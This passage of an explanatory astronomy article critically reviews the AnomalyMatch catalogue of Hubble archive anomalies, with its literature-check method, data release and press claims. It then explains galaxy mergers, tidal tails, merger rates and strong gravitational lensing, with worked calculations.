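The table may also be slightly off. It gives references for four of the eight galaxies with active nuclei, but the text says all but one have a reference. If the text is right, the number of unreferenced anomalies falls by three.

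### How the researchers checked the literature

For each object, O'Ryan and Gómez searched SIMBAD, a database of objects outside the solar system and the papers that mention them. They used a program to find any entry within 3 arcseconds of the object's position and check whether it had a publication attached. They then checked further in ESASky, an ESA web tool that shows images of the same patch of sky from many telescopes, along with catalogues and publications.

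This is a sensible way to check more than a thousand objects quickly, but it can err in both directions.

A SIMBAD search can miss earlier work because SIMBAD does not include every object from every published catalogue. Adding a catalogue to a database can also take a long time. O'Ryan's 2023 list of interacting galaxies, made from the same cutouts, appears in VizieR, a library of published catalogues at the same Strasbourg centre, as *Interacting galaxies from HST archives* (2025). That record dates from 17 July 2025, two months after the journal received the AnomalyMatch paper. VizieR and SIMBAD are separate services, so the date doesn't show what SIMBAD held at the time. Some of the 417 "new" mergers may well be in the 2023 list, and O'Ryan and Gómez report no comparison with it. Anyone can make that comparison, because the files in *Data for: Harnessing the Hubble Space Telescope Archives*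 give a position for every system.

The search can also miss a well-known galaxy because SIMBAD normally lists a galaxy at its centre, while a cutout may be centred on a clump in one of its arms. At a redshift of 0.1, the search radius of 3 arcseconds corresponds to about 18,000 light years, so the search would miss a galaxy like the Milky Way if the cutout were centred on a clump 25,000 light years from the galaxy's centre. The unusual object may also lie off to one side of the cutout. The search circle covers only half the cutout's area, and the corners are 5.3 arcseconds from the middle. The researchers say that widening the view in ESASky revealed the full extent of some mergers and the papers on them, but this works only when someone looks closely enough at the right object.

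The search can also find a paper that has nothing to do with the anomaly. Any publication on any source inside the search circle counted, including a table of brightness measurements for thousands of galaxies. In their printed sample rows, O'Ryan and Gómez mark as referenced a merger about 80 arcseconds from the centre of the Hubble Ultra-Deep Field. That field has some 10,000 galaxies, so a search circle there contains about seven on average. Even if SIMBAD listed only one in seven, a typical circle would still contain an entry.

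Of the 163 nominal sources, 60 (37%) have references, compared with 424 of the 1,173 anomalies in the table (36%). Astronomers are unlikely to have written papers about the nominal sources for their shapes, which are ordinary, so for most objects a reference probably reflects how thoroughly people have studied that part of the sky. The comparison is imperfect because some of the nominal sources are star fields in places such as the Andromeda galaxy, where catalogues are unusually full.

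The count of about 750 new objects could be too high or too low. Some unreferenced objects are probably in catalogues that the search missed. Some referenced ones may still be new in the sense that matters most to a specialist, because an earlier paper listed the galaxy without noticing that it was a lens or a merger.

### Undocumented is not the same as unseen

Press coverage often made a stronger claim than "no reference found". The summary of NASA's release on STScI's website says that hundreds of the objects "had never been seen before", but the article below it says only that they had not been documented in the literature. Scientific American also made the stronger claim in its headline, *AI reveals 800 never-before-seen ‘cosmic anomalies’ in old Hubble images*. Astrobites takes the lack of references to mean that other researchers had not found the objects.

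Hubble had observed all of these objects, and each already had a number in the Hubble Source Catalog. Astronomers knew about the objects they had asked Hubble to observe, and someone may have noticed one in the background without reporting it. No record exists that could settle whether anyone did. O'Ryan and Gómez tested whether SIMBAD or ESASky led them to a publication on each object, and "unreferenced" accurately describes those for which they found none.

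### Using the released data

The Zenodo release contains one table and a folder of images for each type of object. Each row of the table gives the source's number in the Hubble Source Catalog, its right ascension and declination (the sky's equivalents of longitude and latitude), its label, and whether it is referenced. Each image file is named with its source number, so users can match it to its row. The images are the cutouts themselves, so users who want colour or a wider view must get it from the archive.

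O'Ryan and Gómez define the last column in two ways. On Zenodo, it shows whether an object had appeared in the literature before, but in the paper it shows whether they used the literature to classify the object. The Zenodo definition fits the numbers better. According to the paper, the odd galaxies had no literature that could help to classify them, yet 60 of the 164 are referenced.

According to the release, the researchers classified the objects only by eye, so users should treat the unreferenced ones as candidates. Users would be wise to treat many of the referenced ones the same way, since the reference may be to a neighbour or may not cover the object's type. A careful user would search again with a wider radius and in more than one database, then read the papers that turn up.

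The files have changed since version 1 accompanied the preprint in May 2025. For version 1.5, which went to the journal, the researchers revised the list of candidate lenses after feedback from other astronomers, so the version 1 list is out of date. They don't say how many candidates they added or removed. Version 1.6, dated 30 July 2025, followed the referee's comments and added the images of the unknown objects. The published paper gives 138 candidate lenses in its introduction but 140 in its table, 86 of them unreferenced, perhaps because one of the totals is an older count.

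The counts on Zenodo also differ from the table in two places besides the jellyfish galaxies and the globular cluster. Zenodo lists 43 odd galaxies instead of 164, and one supernova remnant instead of two galaxies with supernovae. The 43 is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps copied from the entry for unknown objects. The classes as listed add up to only 1,054, but with 164 odd galaxies and two supernovae they add up to 1,176, the total given on Zenodo. The sizes of the image folders also suggest 164. The largest folder, at 6.6 megabytes, must hold the 629 mergers, or about 10.5 kilobytes per picture. At that size, another folder of 1.8 megabytes would hold roughly 170 pictures, and no other class on the list has close to that many objects.

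The nominal sources have no folder on Zenodo and don't appear in its list of types, although according to the paper the released catalogues include them. Without their pictures, an outside astronomer can't easily check whether O'Ryan was right to reject the 163. VizieR holds a separate copy of the table in a file dated 13 November 2025, a month after the journal accepted the paper, so this copy is probably the closest to the published version.

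## Merging and interacting galaxies

Colliding galaxies are the largest class in the catalogue, with 629 of the 1,339 objects, and 417 of them are unreferenced. O'Ryan and Gómez use "merger" for any galaxies visibly disturbing one another, from two spirals that have passed each other once to a single misshapen galaxy that used to be two.

The stars in colliding galaxies almost never hit each other, because the gaps between them are tens of millions of times wider than the stars. Gravity causes most of the visible distortion by pulling stars and gas into bridges between the two galaxies and tails that stretch away from them.

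### How gravity draws out tails and bridges

Gravity weakens with distance, so a passing galaxy pulls harder on the near side of another galaxy's disc than on its centre, and harder on the centre than on the far side. This difference, the tidal force, stretches the disc both towards and away from the passing galaxy, as the Moon raises a tide on both sides of the Earth.

Until the early 1970s many astronomers doubted that tides could explain the features they saw in photographs. They thought of tides as broad, gentle bulges, and the tails were long and thin. Toomre and Toomre (1972), in *Galactic Bridges and Tails*, showed with simple computer calculations that gravity alone could produce them. (They acknowledged that two little-read papers from the early 1960s, in German, already contained much of the idea.)

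Their model galaxy was a point with the mass of 100 billion Suns, circled by 120 particles in five flat rings. The particles responded to gravity but exerted none. A second heavy point then flew past on a parabola, the path of an object that falls in from far away after starting almost at rest. At its closest it was 82,000 light years from the centre of the galaxy, whose outermost ring had a radius of 49,000 light years.

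These distances give the strength of the tide when both galaxies had the same mass. In units of about 16,000 light years, the companion at closest approach was 5 from the galaxy's centre, 2 from the near edge of the outer ring and 8 from the far edge. Gravity falls with the square of distance, so the companion's pull was 1/25, or 0.040, at the centre, 0.250 at the near edge and 0.016 at the far edge. Only the difference from the pull at the centre distorts the disc, and that was 0.210 on the near side and 0.024 on the far side. The galaxy's own pull on the ring, 3 units out, was 1/9, or 0.111. The tidal force was therefore almost twice the pull that held the stars in orbit at the near edge, and about a fifth of it at the far edge.

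The direction of the companion's passage matters as much as its distance. In 100 million years, the disc's outermost particles turned through about 66 degrees, and the companion, at its closest, moved at a rate of about 61 degrees. A companion moving in the same direction as the disc's rotation therefore kept pace with the nearest particles and pulled on them for a long time, whereas one moving in the opposite direction pulled on each particle only briefly, and Toomre and Toomre found the damage remarkably mild.

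In the same-direction passage, the companion pulled 29 particles from the near side of the disc. They formed a narrow bridge about 100 million years after closest approach, which was nearly unrecognisable 100 million years later. The companion captured 28 of the 29, most of them on long, thin orbits that plunged repeatedly towards its centre.

The far side of the disc produced a tail. The companion pulled the galaxy's centre away from the stars there, which left them lagging behind on wider orbits. Stars a little further in travelled faster and caught up with the slower ones outside them, so a broad stretch of disc bunched into a narrow curved arm. Some of the outermost particles moved fast enough to escape both galaxies, and the tail kept growing. After 500 million years the disc was shaped like a comma. Toomre and Toomre described such a tail as a relic because the encounter that made it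 had ended by then.

Lighter companions make better bridges. When Toomre and Toomre cut the companion's mass to a quarter of the galaxy's, the bridge took longer to form but lasted longer, because the companion captured less of it. The disc also grew a matching arm on the opposite side. Long tails typically need a companion at least as heavy as the galaxy it disturbs. Astronomers can therefore often infer the masses and the direction of the passage from a pair's appearance, though the type of galaxy also affects the response, according to the University of Alabama's astronomy pages.

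Toomre and Toomre's model left out gas, dark matter and the gravity of the disc's own stars. They called neglecting the stars' gravity "an important sin of omission". The model still reproduced the outlines of four real pairs, including the Whirlpool galaxy and its companion. Later simulations that include all three also produce bridges and tails.

### From first passage to a single galaxy

Two galaxies on a parabolic orbit can merge because they have haloes of dark matter, whereas two point masses on the same orbit would separate for good. As a galaxy moves through the other's halo, it attracts material into a wake behind it. The wake's gravity slows the galaxy down, an effect called dynamical friction. The two galaxies then fall back together and pass at a smaller distance. After a few passes, usually over one to a few billion years, their centres merge and they become a single galaxy.

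Each close pass between the galaxies also scatters stars out of their orderly orbits in the disc. If two spirals of similar mass merge and little gas is left, they form a rounded galaxy much like an elliptical. If plenty of gas remains, it can settle into a new disc. Some of the material in the tidal tails falls back and the rest disperses, and the galaxy gradually stops looking unusual.

Tides distort the discs mainly during and after the first close passage, so galaxies that are still approaching each other look undisturbed. O'Ryan and Gómez relied on tidal features to identify mergers, and they acknowledge that this favours late stages, when the disc is badly distorted and has one or more bright cores. It probably also favours some collisions over others at the same stage, because a companion that passes against the disc's rotation leaves weaker marks, and elliptical galaxies have no thin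 disc that tides could pull into a thin tail.

Some of the 629 entries show only one galaxy. In many of these, two galaxies have merged or nearly merged. In others, the partner lies outside the cutout, which is 7.5 arcseconds wide. The two galaxies in Toomre and Toomre's model are 82,000 light years apart. At a redshift of 0.3 they would appear 5.6 arcseconds apart, so a cutout centred on one would not include the centre of the other, even in a corner. At a redshift of 1 the separation would be about 3 arcseconds and both centres would fit. Determining whether an entry is a finished merger therefore requires first checking the surrounding sky in the full archive image.

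### Judging a candidate

The most common mistake is to take two galaxies on the same line of sight for a merger. In their 2023 search, O'Ryan and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the highest-scoring cutouts showed such chance pairs, most of which they later removed. They cite other searches in which people had to discard up to 60% of the candidates. O'Ryan and Gómez don't estimate how many chance pairs remain among the 629, but O'Ryan put 39 overlapping pairs in a separate class because their discs showed little distortion.

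Spectra of both galaxies settle most cases. The difference between two redshifts corresponds to a difference in speed along the line of sight:

speed difference = speed of light × (*z*₂ − *z*₁) / (1 + *z*₁)

Two galaxies at redshifts of 0.300 and 0.301 differ in velocity by about 230 kilometres per second, which is normal for a pair in orbit around each other. At redshifts of 0.30 and 0.31, the difference is 2,300 kilometres per second, far too large for a pair about to merge. Astronomers often set the limit at around 500 kilometres per second.

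The convincing cases of interaction have both a match in redshift and a tidal feature, because a match in redshift alone is not proof. If the expansion of the universe caused the whole velocity difference of 230 kilometres per second, the galaxies would be about nine million light years apart, too far to disturb each other.

Many galaxies have only a photometric redshift, which astronomers estimate from brightness through several filters rather than from a spectrum. An error of 0.03 is respectable for this method, but at a redshift of 0.3 it corresponds to a velocity error of nearly 7,000 kilometres per second. Photometric redshifts can therefore show that two galaxies that look close together are actually far apart, but they aren't precise enough to confirm a merger.

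Clumpy galaxies can be mistaken for mergers because a large knot of young stars can look like the core of a second galaxy. O'Ryan and Gómez looked for distortion of the whole disc before they called such an object a merger, and took several extra "cores" as a sign of clumps. Spectra from many points across the galaxy are more reliable because they show how each part moves. Clumps rotate smoothly with the disc, with one side approaching and the other receding, whereas a second galaxy usually moves at a speed that doesn't fit this pattern.

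A loosely wound spiral arm can look like a tidal tail, and the network misidentified an arm as a tail in at least one case. An ordinary arm usually starts in the disc and has a matching arm on the other side, while a tail tends to reach well beyond the disc, often on one side only. These differences are not conclusive, because in Toomre and Toomre's calculations a small companion gave the disc two arms, one pointing at the companion and one opposite. A well-formed spiral with a small neighbour may therefore be part of an interacting pair.

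### The 2023 catalogue and the 417 "new" mergers

O'Ryan and colleagues' earlier catalogue of interacting galaxies is 35 times as large as the merger class in the new catalogue. To build it, they used Zoobot, a neural network trained to describe galaxies using Galaxy Zoo volunteers' answers, and retrained it on 16,270 images, half of which showed interacting galaxies. They accepted only scores of at least 0.95. In a test on labelled images, this limit kept contamination to about 2% but excluded roughly half the real interacting galaxies.

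Of the 126 million sources, 195,688 passed, and merging duplicates left 54,757 candidates. To remove chance pairs without using redshifts, the team used Zoobot's internal description of each image to map the galaxies, placing similar-looking ones close together. Chance pairs and star fields gathered near the edges of the map, so the team cut those regions, leaving 41,065 candidates. Merging duplicates again reduced the number to 27,720. O'Ryan then rejected 5,794 by eye, leaving the final 21,926.

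Only 3,037 of these, about 14%, had a measured redshift in the databases, and seven in eight of those were at a redshift of 1 or less. The team found that single clumpy galaxies were a particular source of error at greater distances, where patches of young stars stand out in F814W images.

O'Ryan and Gómez do not report comparing the 417 unreferenced mergers with this list. They evidently had its files, though, because the three discs they began training with carry source numbers from the 2023 work.

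SIMBAD, the database they searched, seems not to have linked to the 2023 catalogue already, so it probably didn't remove the overlap automatically. The team found references for 34% of their systems in 2023 and for the same share of mergers in the new catalogue. If the two lists overlap substantially and SIMBAD had included the older one, the share should have risen, although the narrower search radius in the new work would have lowered it somewhat. The count also stayed the same between O'Ryan and Gómez's preprint and the journal version, although VizieR created its record of the 2023 catalogue in between.

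If the 2023 search caught about half of the interacting galaxies in the images, as its test implied, its list could already include around 200 of the 417 mergers. This rough guess could be too high because the later cuts removed some real mergers, or too low because the AnomalyMatch mergers are unusually striking and so perhaps easier to catch. Until someone compares the lists, it is safer to call them "417 mergers without a reference in the databases searched" than "417 new mergers".

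The comparison is simple, but matching source numbers alone would miss some systems, because the two projects may have kept different cutouts of the same merger. A match by position within 10 arcseconds would catch most of them. If the 21,926 systems were spread evenly over 10,000 camera fields, about seven of the 417 would match one by accident, few enough to check by eye. (The real number would be higher, since the systems crowd into the well-known deep fields.)

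O'Ryan and colleagues were more careful about claiming novelty in 2023. They had 14,404 systems without references but did not claim to have discovered them, because others had already recorded them in the backgrounds of earlier surveys.

### From counting mergers to a merger rate

Astronomers want to know how often galaxies merge. They count the galaxies that look like mergers at one moment and divide their share of all galaxies by the time for which a merger stays recognisable:

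merger rate = merger fraction / visibility time

If 5% of galaxies look like mergers and each merger is visible for 0.5 billion years, the rate is 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1 mergers per galaxy per billion years. An average galaxy would then merge once every ten billion years. If mergers are instead visible for a billion years, the same 5% gives half that rate.

Astronomers use simulations to estimate how long a merger stays visible, and the visibility time depends on which features they count. A bridge may last 100 million years and a tail several times as long, while a close pair can count as a merger before either galaxy shows any distortion. *Constraining the major merger history of z ∼ 3-9 galaxies using JADES* (2025) uses an assumed visibility time to convert the close-pair fraction into a merger rate. *Probing the Merger Rates of Supermassive Black Holes and Galaxies* (2025) proposes an independent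 check using gravitational waves. When two galaxies merge, their central black holes may eventually merge too, and LISA, a planned space detector, should detect the resulting waves.

The AnomalyMatch catalogue does not give a merger fraction, because it has a count of mergers but no matching count of galaxies. Dividing 629 by 99.6 million cutouts and then by 0.5 billion years would give the absurd result of one merger per galaxy every 79 trillion years. The cutouts include star fields, repeated views of the same galaxy and sources too faint to show a tail, and the list of mergers ends at rank 5,000, where the researchers stopped looking. Calculating the fraction requires a defined set of galaxies, usually above a certain mass and within a certain redshift range, and an estimate of how many mergers the search missed.

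Recent studies disagree about how common mergers are among distant galaxies, even when they use the same telescope. The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) observes in the infrared and can see much more distant galaxies than Hubble. *Investigating the role of mergers in galaxy assembly in the early Universe* (2026) uses JWST to identify mergers by how unevenly a galaxy's light is distributed among the pixels and how far its brightest patches lie from the centre. It reports a merger fraction between 5% and 15%, with no significant change from a redshift of about 0.5 to about 9. *The JWST Emission Line Survey (JELS)* (2025) counts close pairs instead and reports 43 ± 11% at a redshift of 6.1, when the universe was about 900 million years old. This is roughly eight times the figure for nearby galaxies.

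Part of the gap comes from the methods, since two galaxies can be close for a long time before their shapes change. The 2026 study found that different methods all showed no strong trend in the fraction beyond a redshift of about 1, but gave different values for it. It also suggests that an earlier, higher estimate included foreground galaxies that had not been removed by eye, which is the chance-pair problem again. The 2025 survey cites evidence that the fraction rises from the present day back to a redshift of about 3 and then levels off. The two papers agree that the fraction is fairly steady in the early universe but disagree on how high it is.

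### Growth, new stars and black holes

In the standard account of cosmic history, large galaxies grew partly by absorbing smaller ones, but how much of their growth came from mergers is uncertain. The JADES study found that between redshifts of about 3 and 9, major mergers (those between galaxies of comparable mass) added mass about five times more slowly than star formation did. Mergers may therefore have been the smaller source of growth even if they were frequent. However, the comparison leaves out any extra star formation that the mergers triggered.

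Unlike stars, gas clouds collide when galaxies meet. During an encounter, gas loses some of the rotation that kept it in orbit and sinks towards the centre, where it can become dense enough to form stars in a burst. An encounter can matter even if the galaxies do not merge soon. According to *Transient Mass Transfer and Bridges*, a passing galaxy can take a good deal of gas from its neighbour, and the disturbance can affect both discs for a long time.

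O'Ryan and colleagues had colours and redshifts for 2,993 of their interacting systems. Those at redshifts below 0.18 were almost all blue, the colour of galaxies with many young stars, while more distant ones were a mixture of blue and red. This fits the idea that encounters trigger star formation, but it is weak evidence because the systems with redshifts are a haphazard selection and the team did not compare them with a matched set of undisturbed galaxies.

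If gas sinks to a galaxy's centre, it can feed the black hole there and power an active nucleus. Astronomers have disputed for decades whether mergers are the main way this happens. The largest recent test used Euclid, an ESA space telescope that began a survey of a third of the sky in 2023. In *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). First Euclid statistical study of galaxy mergers*, La Marca, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated galaxies, whose merger histories are known exactly. They then applied it to real galaxies at redshifts from 0.5 to 2. It classified 105,037 as mergers and 254,564 as non-mergers, and left another 204,082 undecided.

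Active nuclei were two to six times as common in the mergers as in comparable non-mergers, depending on how the team identified the nuclei. The excess was largest for nuclei identified by their infrared colours. The samples ranged from 160 active nuclei identified from spectra to 23,338 identified by measuring a bright point of light at the centre of the image.

The classifications are less pure than the test results suggest. In tests on simulated images, half of which showed mergers, 80% of the galaxies the network called mergers were mergers. At the same error rates, that percentage falls when mergers are rarer. Among 100 galaxies with 20 mergers, the network would correctly flag about 14 and wrongly flag about 14 others. Random mistakes blur the difference between the two groups, so the true excess could be larger than the measured one. More seriously, a bright nucleus might itself make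 a galaxy look like a merger. To guard against this, the team added artificial points of light to a fifth of the simulated galaxies.

La Marca and colleagues cite eight studies that found a clear link between mergers and active nuclei, and eight that found mergers less important than slower processes inside galaxies. Much of the disagreement may arise because some studies test whether mergers make an active nucleus more likely, while others test whether most active nuclei are in merging galaxies. If 100 galaxies in 1,000 are mergers, and 3% of the mergers but only 1% of the rest have active nuclei, then mergers triple the chance of an active nucleus, yet nine of the twelve active nuclei are in galaxies that are not merging.

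The brightness of the nucleus probably matters as well. In the Euclid sample, at redshifts below 0.9, mergers made up at least half of the galaxies whose nuclei were about five billion times as luminous as the Sun. At higher redshifts, they became the majority only when the nuclei were about fifty times brighter than that. La Marca and colleagues suggest that slow internal processes may feed most faint nuclei, while mergers are needed for the most powerful ones. That would explain some of the conflicting results, but not all, because several other studies have looked for a link with brightness and found none.

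## Gravitational lenses, cluster arcs and lensed quasars

Two galaxies that share a line of sight but are not merging contaminate a catalogue of mergers. If they line up almost exactly, the nearer galaxy acts as a gravitational lens and bends the farther one's light into an arc, a ring or several images.

O'Ryan and Gómez sorted these objects by what bends the light and what lies behind it. They list 140 candidate lenses, in which a single galaxy bends the light; 39 gravitational arcs, in which a galaxy cluster does; and five lensed quasars. Of these, 86 lenses and 20 arcs are unreferenced, while all five quasars were already known.

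### How an alignment makes arcs, rings and multiple images

General relativity predicts that light bends towards any mass it passes. A ray that grazes the Sun turns by only 1.75 arcseconds, and a ray that crosses a large galaxy turns by about the same amount. Over billions of light years, that is enough for rays that left a source in slightly different directions to meet at one telescope, so an observer sees the source in more than one place.

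Treu (2026), in *Cosmology with strong gravitational lenses*, a review of the field, describes the geometry with the lens equation:

β = θ − α

β, θ and α are all angles on the sky. β is where the source would appear without the lens, measured from the lens's centre. θ is the position of an image, and α is the shift that the lens produces there. Each value of θ that solves the equation corresponds to an image.

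The simplest useful model of a lens galaxy is the singular isothermal sphere, a round mass whose density falls with the square of the distance from its centre. It shifts every image outwards by the same angle, the Einstein radius:

θ_E = 4π (σ/c)² · D_ls / D_s

The formula gives θ_E in radians. σ is the velocity dispersion, the spread in the speeds of the galaxy's stars along our line of sight, and c is the speed of light. D_ls is the distance from the lens to the source, and D_s is the distance from us to the source. Both are angular diameter distances, which equal an object's true width divided by the angle it covers on the sky.

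For a lens at a redshift of 0.5 and a source at 1.5, D_s is 5.7 billion light years and D_ls is 3.2 billion, so D_ls/D_s is 0.57. These distances assume a Hubble constant of 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec and that matter makes up 30% of the universe's energy. With a σ of 250 kilometres per second, which is typical of a massive elliptical, 4π(σ/c)² is 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ radians, or 1.8 arcseconds. The Einstein radius is therefore about 1.0 arcsecond, or 20 pixels in a cutout.

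The Einstein radius also gives the mass inside it:

M_E = θ_E² c² D_l D_s / (4 G D_ls)

G is the gravitational constant and D_l is the distance to the lens, here 4.1 billion light years. The calculated mass is about 2.8 × 10¹¹ solar masses within some 20,000 light years of our line of sight through the galaxy's centre. For a round lens, the calculation needs only an angle and some distances, and it works whether or not the matter emits light. According to Treu, astronomers with good data can measure the Einstein radius to 1–2%.

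If a lens has an Einstein radius of 1.0 arcsecond and the source lies 0.3 arcseconds to the right of the lens centre, one image appears 1.3 arcseconds to the right and another 0.7 arcseconds to the left. If the source is exactly behind the centre, it appears as a ring with a radius of 1.0 arcsecond. If it is more than 1.0 arcsecond off centre, only one image remains. Real galaxies are usually somewhat flattened, and a flattened lens can produce four images of a source close to the centre.

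In this model the lens stretches the source around the ring but not outwards, so arcs are long and thin. The two images in the example are about 4.3 and 2.3 times as long as the source would appear without the lens. They are also brighter by the same factors, because lensing enlarges a source without changing the brightness of each patch of its surface.

### Why cluster arcs overflow a cutout

The Einstein radius grows with the square of σ. A cluster whose galaxies have a velocity dispersion of 1,000 kilometres per second, four times the value in the example, therefore has an Einstein radius 16 times as large at the same distances, or about 16 arcseconds. A cutout extends only 3.75 arcseconds from its centre to each side, so one centred on the cluster's main galaxy would show no arc.

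A cutout centred on the arc shows only a short piece of it. Across 7.5 arcseconds, a circle with a radius of 16 arcseconds departs from a straight line by only about 0.4 arcseconds, so the piece could easily be mistaken for an edge-on galaxy or a tidal tail. O'Ryan and Gómez had to use the wider view in ESASky to see these arcs in full.

The size of a cluster lens also makes the count of 20 unreferenced arcs less certain. A database may list the cluster at its centre, 16 arcseconds from the arc and outside the 3-arcsecond search radius. An arc could therefore count as unreferenced even if astronomers have studied its cluster for years. The check in ESASky should have caught the obvious cases.

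The boundary between galaxy lenses and cluster arcs is a matter of convention. Massive galaxies often sit at the centres of groups, and a single galaxy inside a cluster can act as a lens, with the cluster's mass adding to its effect. A lens near a cluster can therefore still be a galaxy lens. The size of the arc is a better guide, because arcs around single galaxies usually have radii of an arcsecond or two.

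### Judging a lens by eye

O'Ryan and Gómez expect spiral arms to be the main contaminant among the 140 candidates. A faint arm on one side of a bright core looks much like a lensed arc. In a greyscale image, a lensed arc only sometimes differs enough in brightness from the galaxy to be told apart from a spiral arm.

Shape is more useful for telling lensed arcs from spiral arms and tidal tails. A lensed arc curves around the centre of the lens at a nearly constant distance, while a spiral arm winds inwards and joins the disc. A tidal tail tends to lead away from its galaxy. Rings are harder to tell apart, because a ring of a galaxy's own stars and an Einstein ring can both surround a bright core at a similar distance.

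The best evidence of lensing in a single Hubble image is a counter-image, a second image of the same source on the opposite side of the lens. In the model above, the two images are always two Einstein radii apart, and the one closer to the lens is fainter. A symmetrical spiral galaxy also has features on both sides, but they rarely match in detail.

A missing counter-image does not rule out a lens. If the source is 0.8 arcseconds off centre instead of 0.3, the images appear at 1.8 and 0.2 arcseconds, and the inner image is only a ninth as bright as the outer. In a cutout, the glow of the lens galaxy's core would probably hide the inner image.

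### The 2022 search of Hubble's archive

Volunteers had already searched much of the same archive for lenses. *Hubble Asteroid Hunter* (Garvin, Kruk and colleagues, 2022) used a project in which volunteers looked for asteroid trails in Hubble images and could tag anything that looked like a lens. The 11,482 volunteers inspected 145,396 images covering about 27 square degrees of sky, and ten people looked at each image.

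The volunteers tagged 2,354 images. Three members of the team inspected them all and selected 417 different candidates. They set aside 165 that were the intended targets of Hubble's observations, leaving 252 that had turned up by chance. They then agreed on a grade for each of these. Grade A candidates are almost certainly lenses and usually show an image and a counter-image. Grade B candidates are highly probable lenses, and grade C candidates are possible lenses, usually with a single arc and no clear counter-image.

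| Grade | New candidates | Already published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 33 | 78 |
| B | 74 | 15 | 89 |
| C | 79 | 6 | 85 |
| Total | 198 | 54 | 252 |

Of the published candidates, 61% have grade A, compared with 23% of the new ones. Garvin and colleagues think this shows they graded new candidates conservatively. A simpler explanation is that other astronomers had already found the obvious lenses. The same probably applies to the AnomalyMatch candidates, so the 86 without references may be less secure on average than the 54 with them. O'Ryan and Gómez assigned no grades, so users have to look at each picture to tell the near-certain lenses from the possible ones.

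The fairer comparison is 417 with 140, although Garvin's team also used a second camera and many filters. Comparing 252 with 140 would be misleading because the AnomalyMatch list includes lenses that Hubble observed on purpose. The volunteers also saw fields 80 arcseconds or more across, and the brightness scaling in their images brought out faint features better than the linear scaling of the cutouts. The AnomalyMatch list stopped at rank 5,000, and mergers took up much of it.

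Some of the 86 "new" lenses may be in Garvin's 2022 list of 252 candidates. O'Ryan and Gómez do not cite that search in their journal paper or report a comparison with it, although Gómez and colleagues mention the candidates in their description of the method. If SIMBAD, the database O'Ryan and Gómez searched, already included Garvin's list, any matches should be among the 54 referenced lenses instead. Both catalogues give positions, so readers can check them for overlap.

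Garvin's team also checked the literature more thoroughly. They searched ESASky and a second database, NED, then asked the 96 astronomers who had led the observations whether they had published the objects.

Of the 198 new lens candidates from 2022, 124 lie within 3 arcminutes of the centre of a known or suspected galaxy cluster. But in 20 of the 21 new grade A candidates near a cluster, a single galaxy causes most of the lensing.

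### Confirming a lens

Colour is the easiest extra evidence to get. Most lens galaxies are massive red ellipticals, while many of the galaxies behind them are forming stars and look blue. Gravity bends all wavelengths equally, so images of one source should have the same colour unless dust in the lens reddens one of them. A user can check whether Hubble also observed the field through another filter.

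A blue arc beside a red galaxy does not prove that the galaxy is a lens. *DESI Strong Lens Foundry II* (2025), a study based on spectra from the DESI instrument in Arizona, compares three objects that fit this description in images from ground-based telescopes. The spectra confirmed one as a lens and ruled out the other two. Astronomers judging by eye had given one of the rejected objects grade B, the same grade as the real lens. Three objects are far too few to estimate an error rate, and Hubble's images are sharper, but the comparison shows that even careful grading by eye can be wrong.

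Spectra can settle such cases because a lensed source is farther away than its lens and so has a higher redshift, while a spiral arm, a ring of stars or a tidal tail has the same redshift as its galaxy. The arc's redshift can be difficult to measure because the arc is faint and close to something much brighter. For wide arcs, a spectrograph's optical fibre, typically 2 arcseconds across, may collect too little light from the source when it is pointed at the lens.

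Garvin's team found one promising case in existing data, a grade A candidate whose lens galaxy has a redshift of 0.65. The spectrum also contains emission lines that don't fit that redshift but match carbon, helium and oxygen in a galaxy at a redshift of about 1.67. The team considers this second value probable and wants a better spectrum to confirm it.

The formula for the Einstein radius provides another test of this candidate. The lens galaxy's measured velocity dispersion of 269 ± 48 kilometres per second gives an Einstein radius of about 1.0 arcsecond, with an error of nearly 0.4. This agrees loosely with the arc's measured radius of about 0.6 arcseconds. If the formula had given 0.1 arcseconds, the second galaxy would more likely be an ordinary background object, too far from the line of sight to have several images.

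Astronomers can test a candidate further with a full lens model. They assume a mass distribution for the lens, usually an ellipse whose density falls as a power of radius, and use the lens equation to trace each part of the arc back to the source. They then adjust the mass until all the images map to a single, plausible galaxy. Many models can fit one short arc, so a good fit to it proves little. A good fit is stronger evidence when there are two arcs and a counter-image, each with its own bright knots, because a model is much less likely to match all of them by chance.

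O'Ryan and Gómez revised their list after feedback from other astronomers, but they did not model or confirm any of the candidates, which they say need modelling or further observations. Anyone who wants to use a candidate should first check for newer work in SLED, a database of strong lenses. A specialised check can also show that a candidate was already known. *The promise of self-supervised and active learning for Strong Lens discovery* (2026), a search of images from a ground-based survey, also produced 140 good candidates, and SLED and other lists of lenses already contained 59 of them.

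### Dark matter in galaxies

The mass inside an Einstein ring includes stars, gas and dark matter. Astronomers can estimate the mass of the stars from their light and subtract it. If the stars inside the ring in the example galaxy had a mass of 1.8 × 10¹¹ solar masses, about 10¹¹ solar masses would remain, and an elliptical has too little gas to account for that. The estimate for the stars is the least certain part, because faint dwarf stars add mass but almost no light.

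The speeds of stars near the galaxy's centre depend on the mass there, so combining them with measurements of the ring shows how quickly the density falls with distance. In nearby massive ellipticals, the total density falls roughly as the inverse square of the distance, as in the simple model, although neither the stars nor the dark matter follow that rule separately. Garvin and colleagues note a dispute about whether the rule held in earlier times. Several lensing studies suggest that the fall has become slightly steeper since a redshift of 1, but studies of stellar motions and simulations point to little change. More distant lenses would help, and a new search can supply them if someone measures their redshifts.

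Lenses can also reveal clumps of dark matter that contain no stars. The standard theory holds that dark matter is "cold", meaning that its particles moved slowly in the early universe and interact only through gravity. It predicts that every large halo contains many smaller ones, called subhaloes, with roughly eight times as many for each tenfold decrease in mass. Subhaloes below about 10⁷ solar masses should hold hardly any stars or gas, but they must exist if the theory is right.

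A clump of 10⁸ solar masses, treated as a single point at the distances in the example, has an Einstein radius of only about 0.02 arcseconds, less than half a pixel in a cutout. Astronomers can detect such a clump only if it lies close to a lensed image, where it can kink a bright arc or open a gap in it. Finding clumps from these distortions is called gravitational imaging. Astronomers have used it to find individual clumps of 10⁸ to 10⁹ solar masses in Hubble images. In 2025, they found one of about 10⁶ solar masses using networks of radio telescopes, which make much sharper images.

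Another method uses quasars with four images. A clump near one image can change that image's brightness by a factor of two or more while hardly moving it, so astronomers compare the brightness of all four images with the predictions of a smooth lens model. Single stars in the lens galaxy cause similar changes if the light comes from a very small region, as a quasar's visible light does. Observers therefore prefer to measure mid-infrared light from the warm dust around the quasar, which covers a large enough region that individual stars have little effect.

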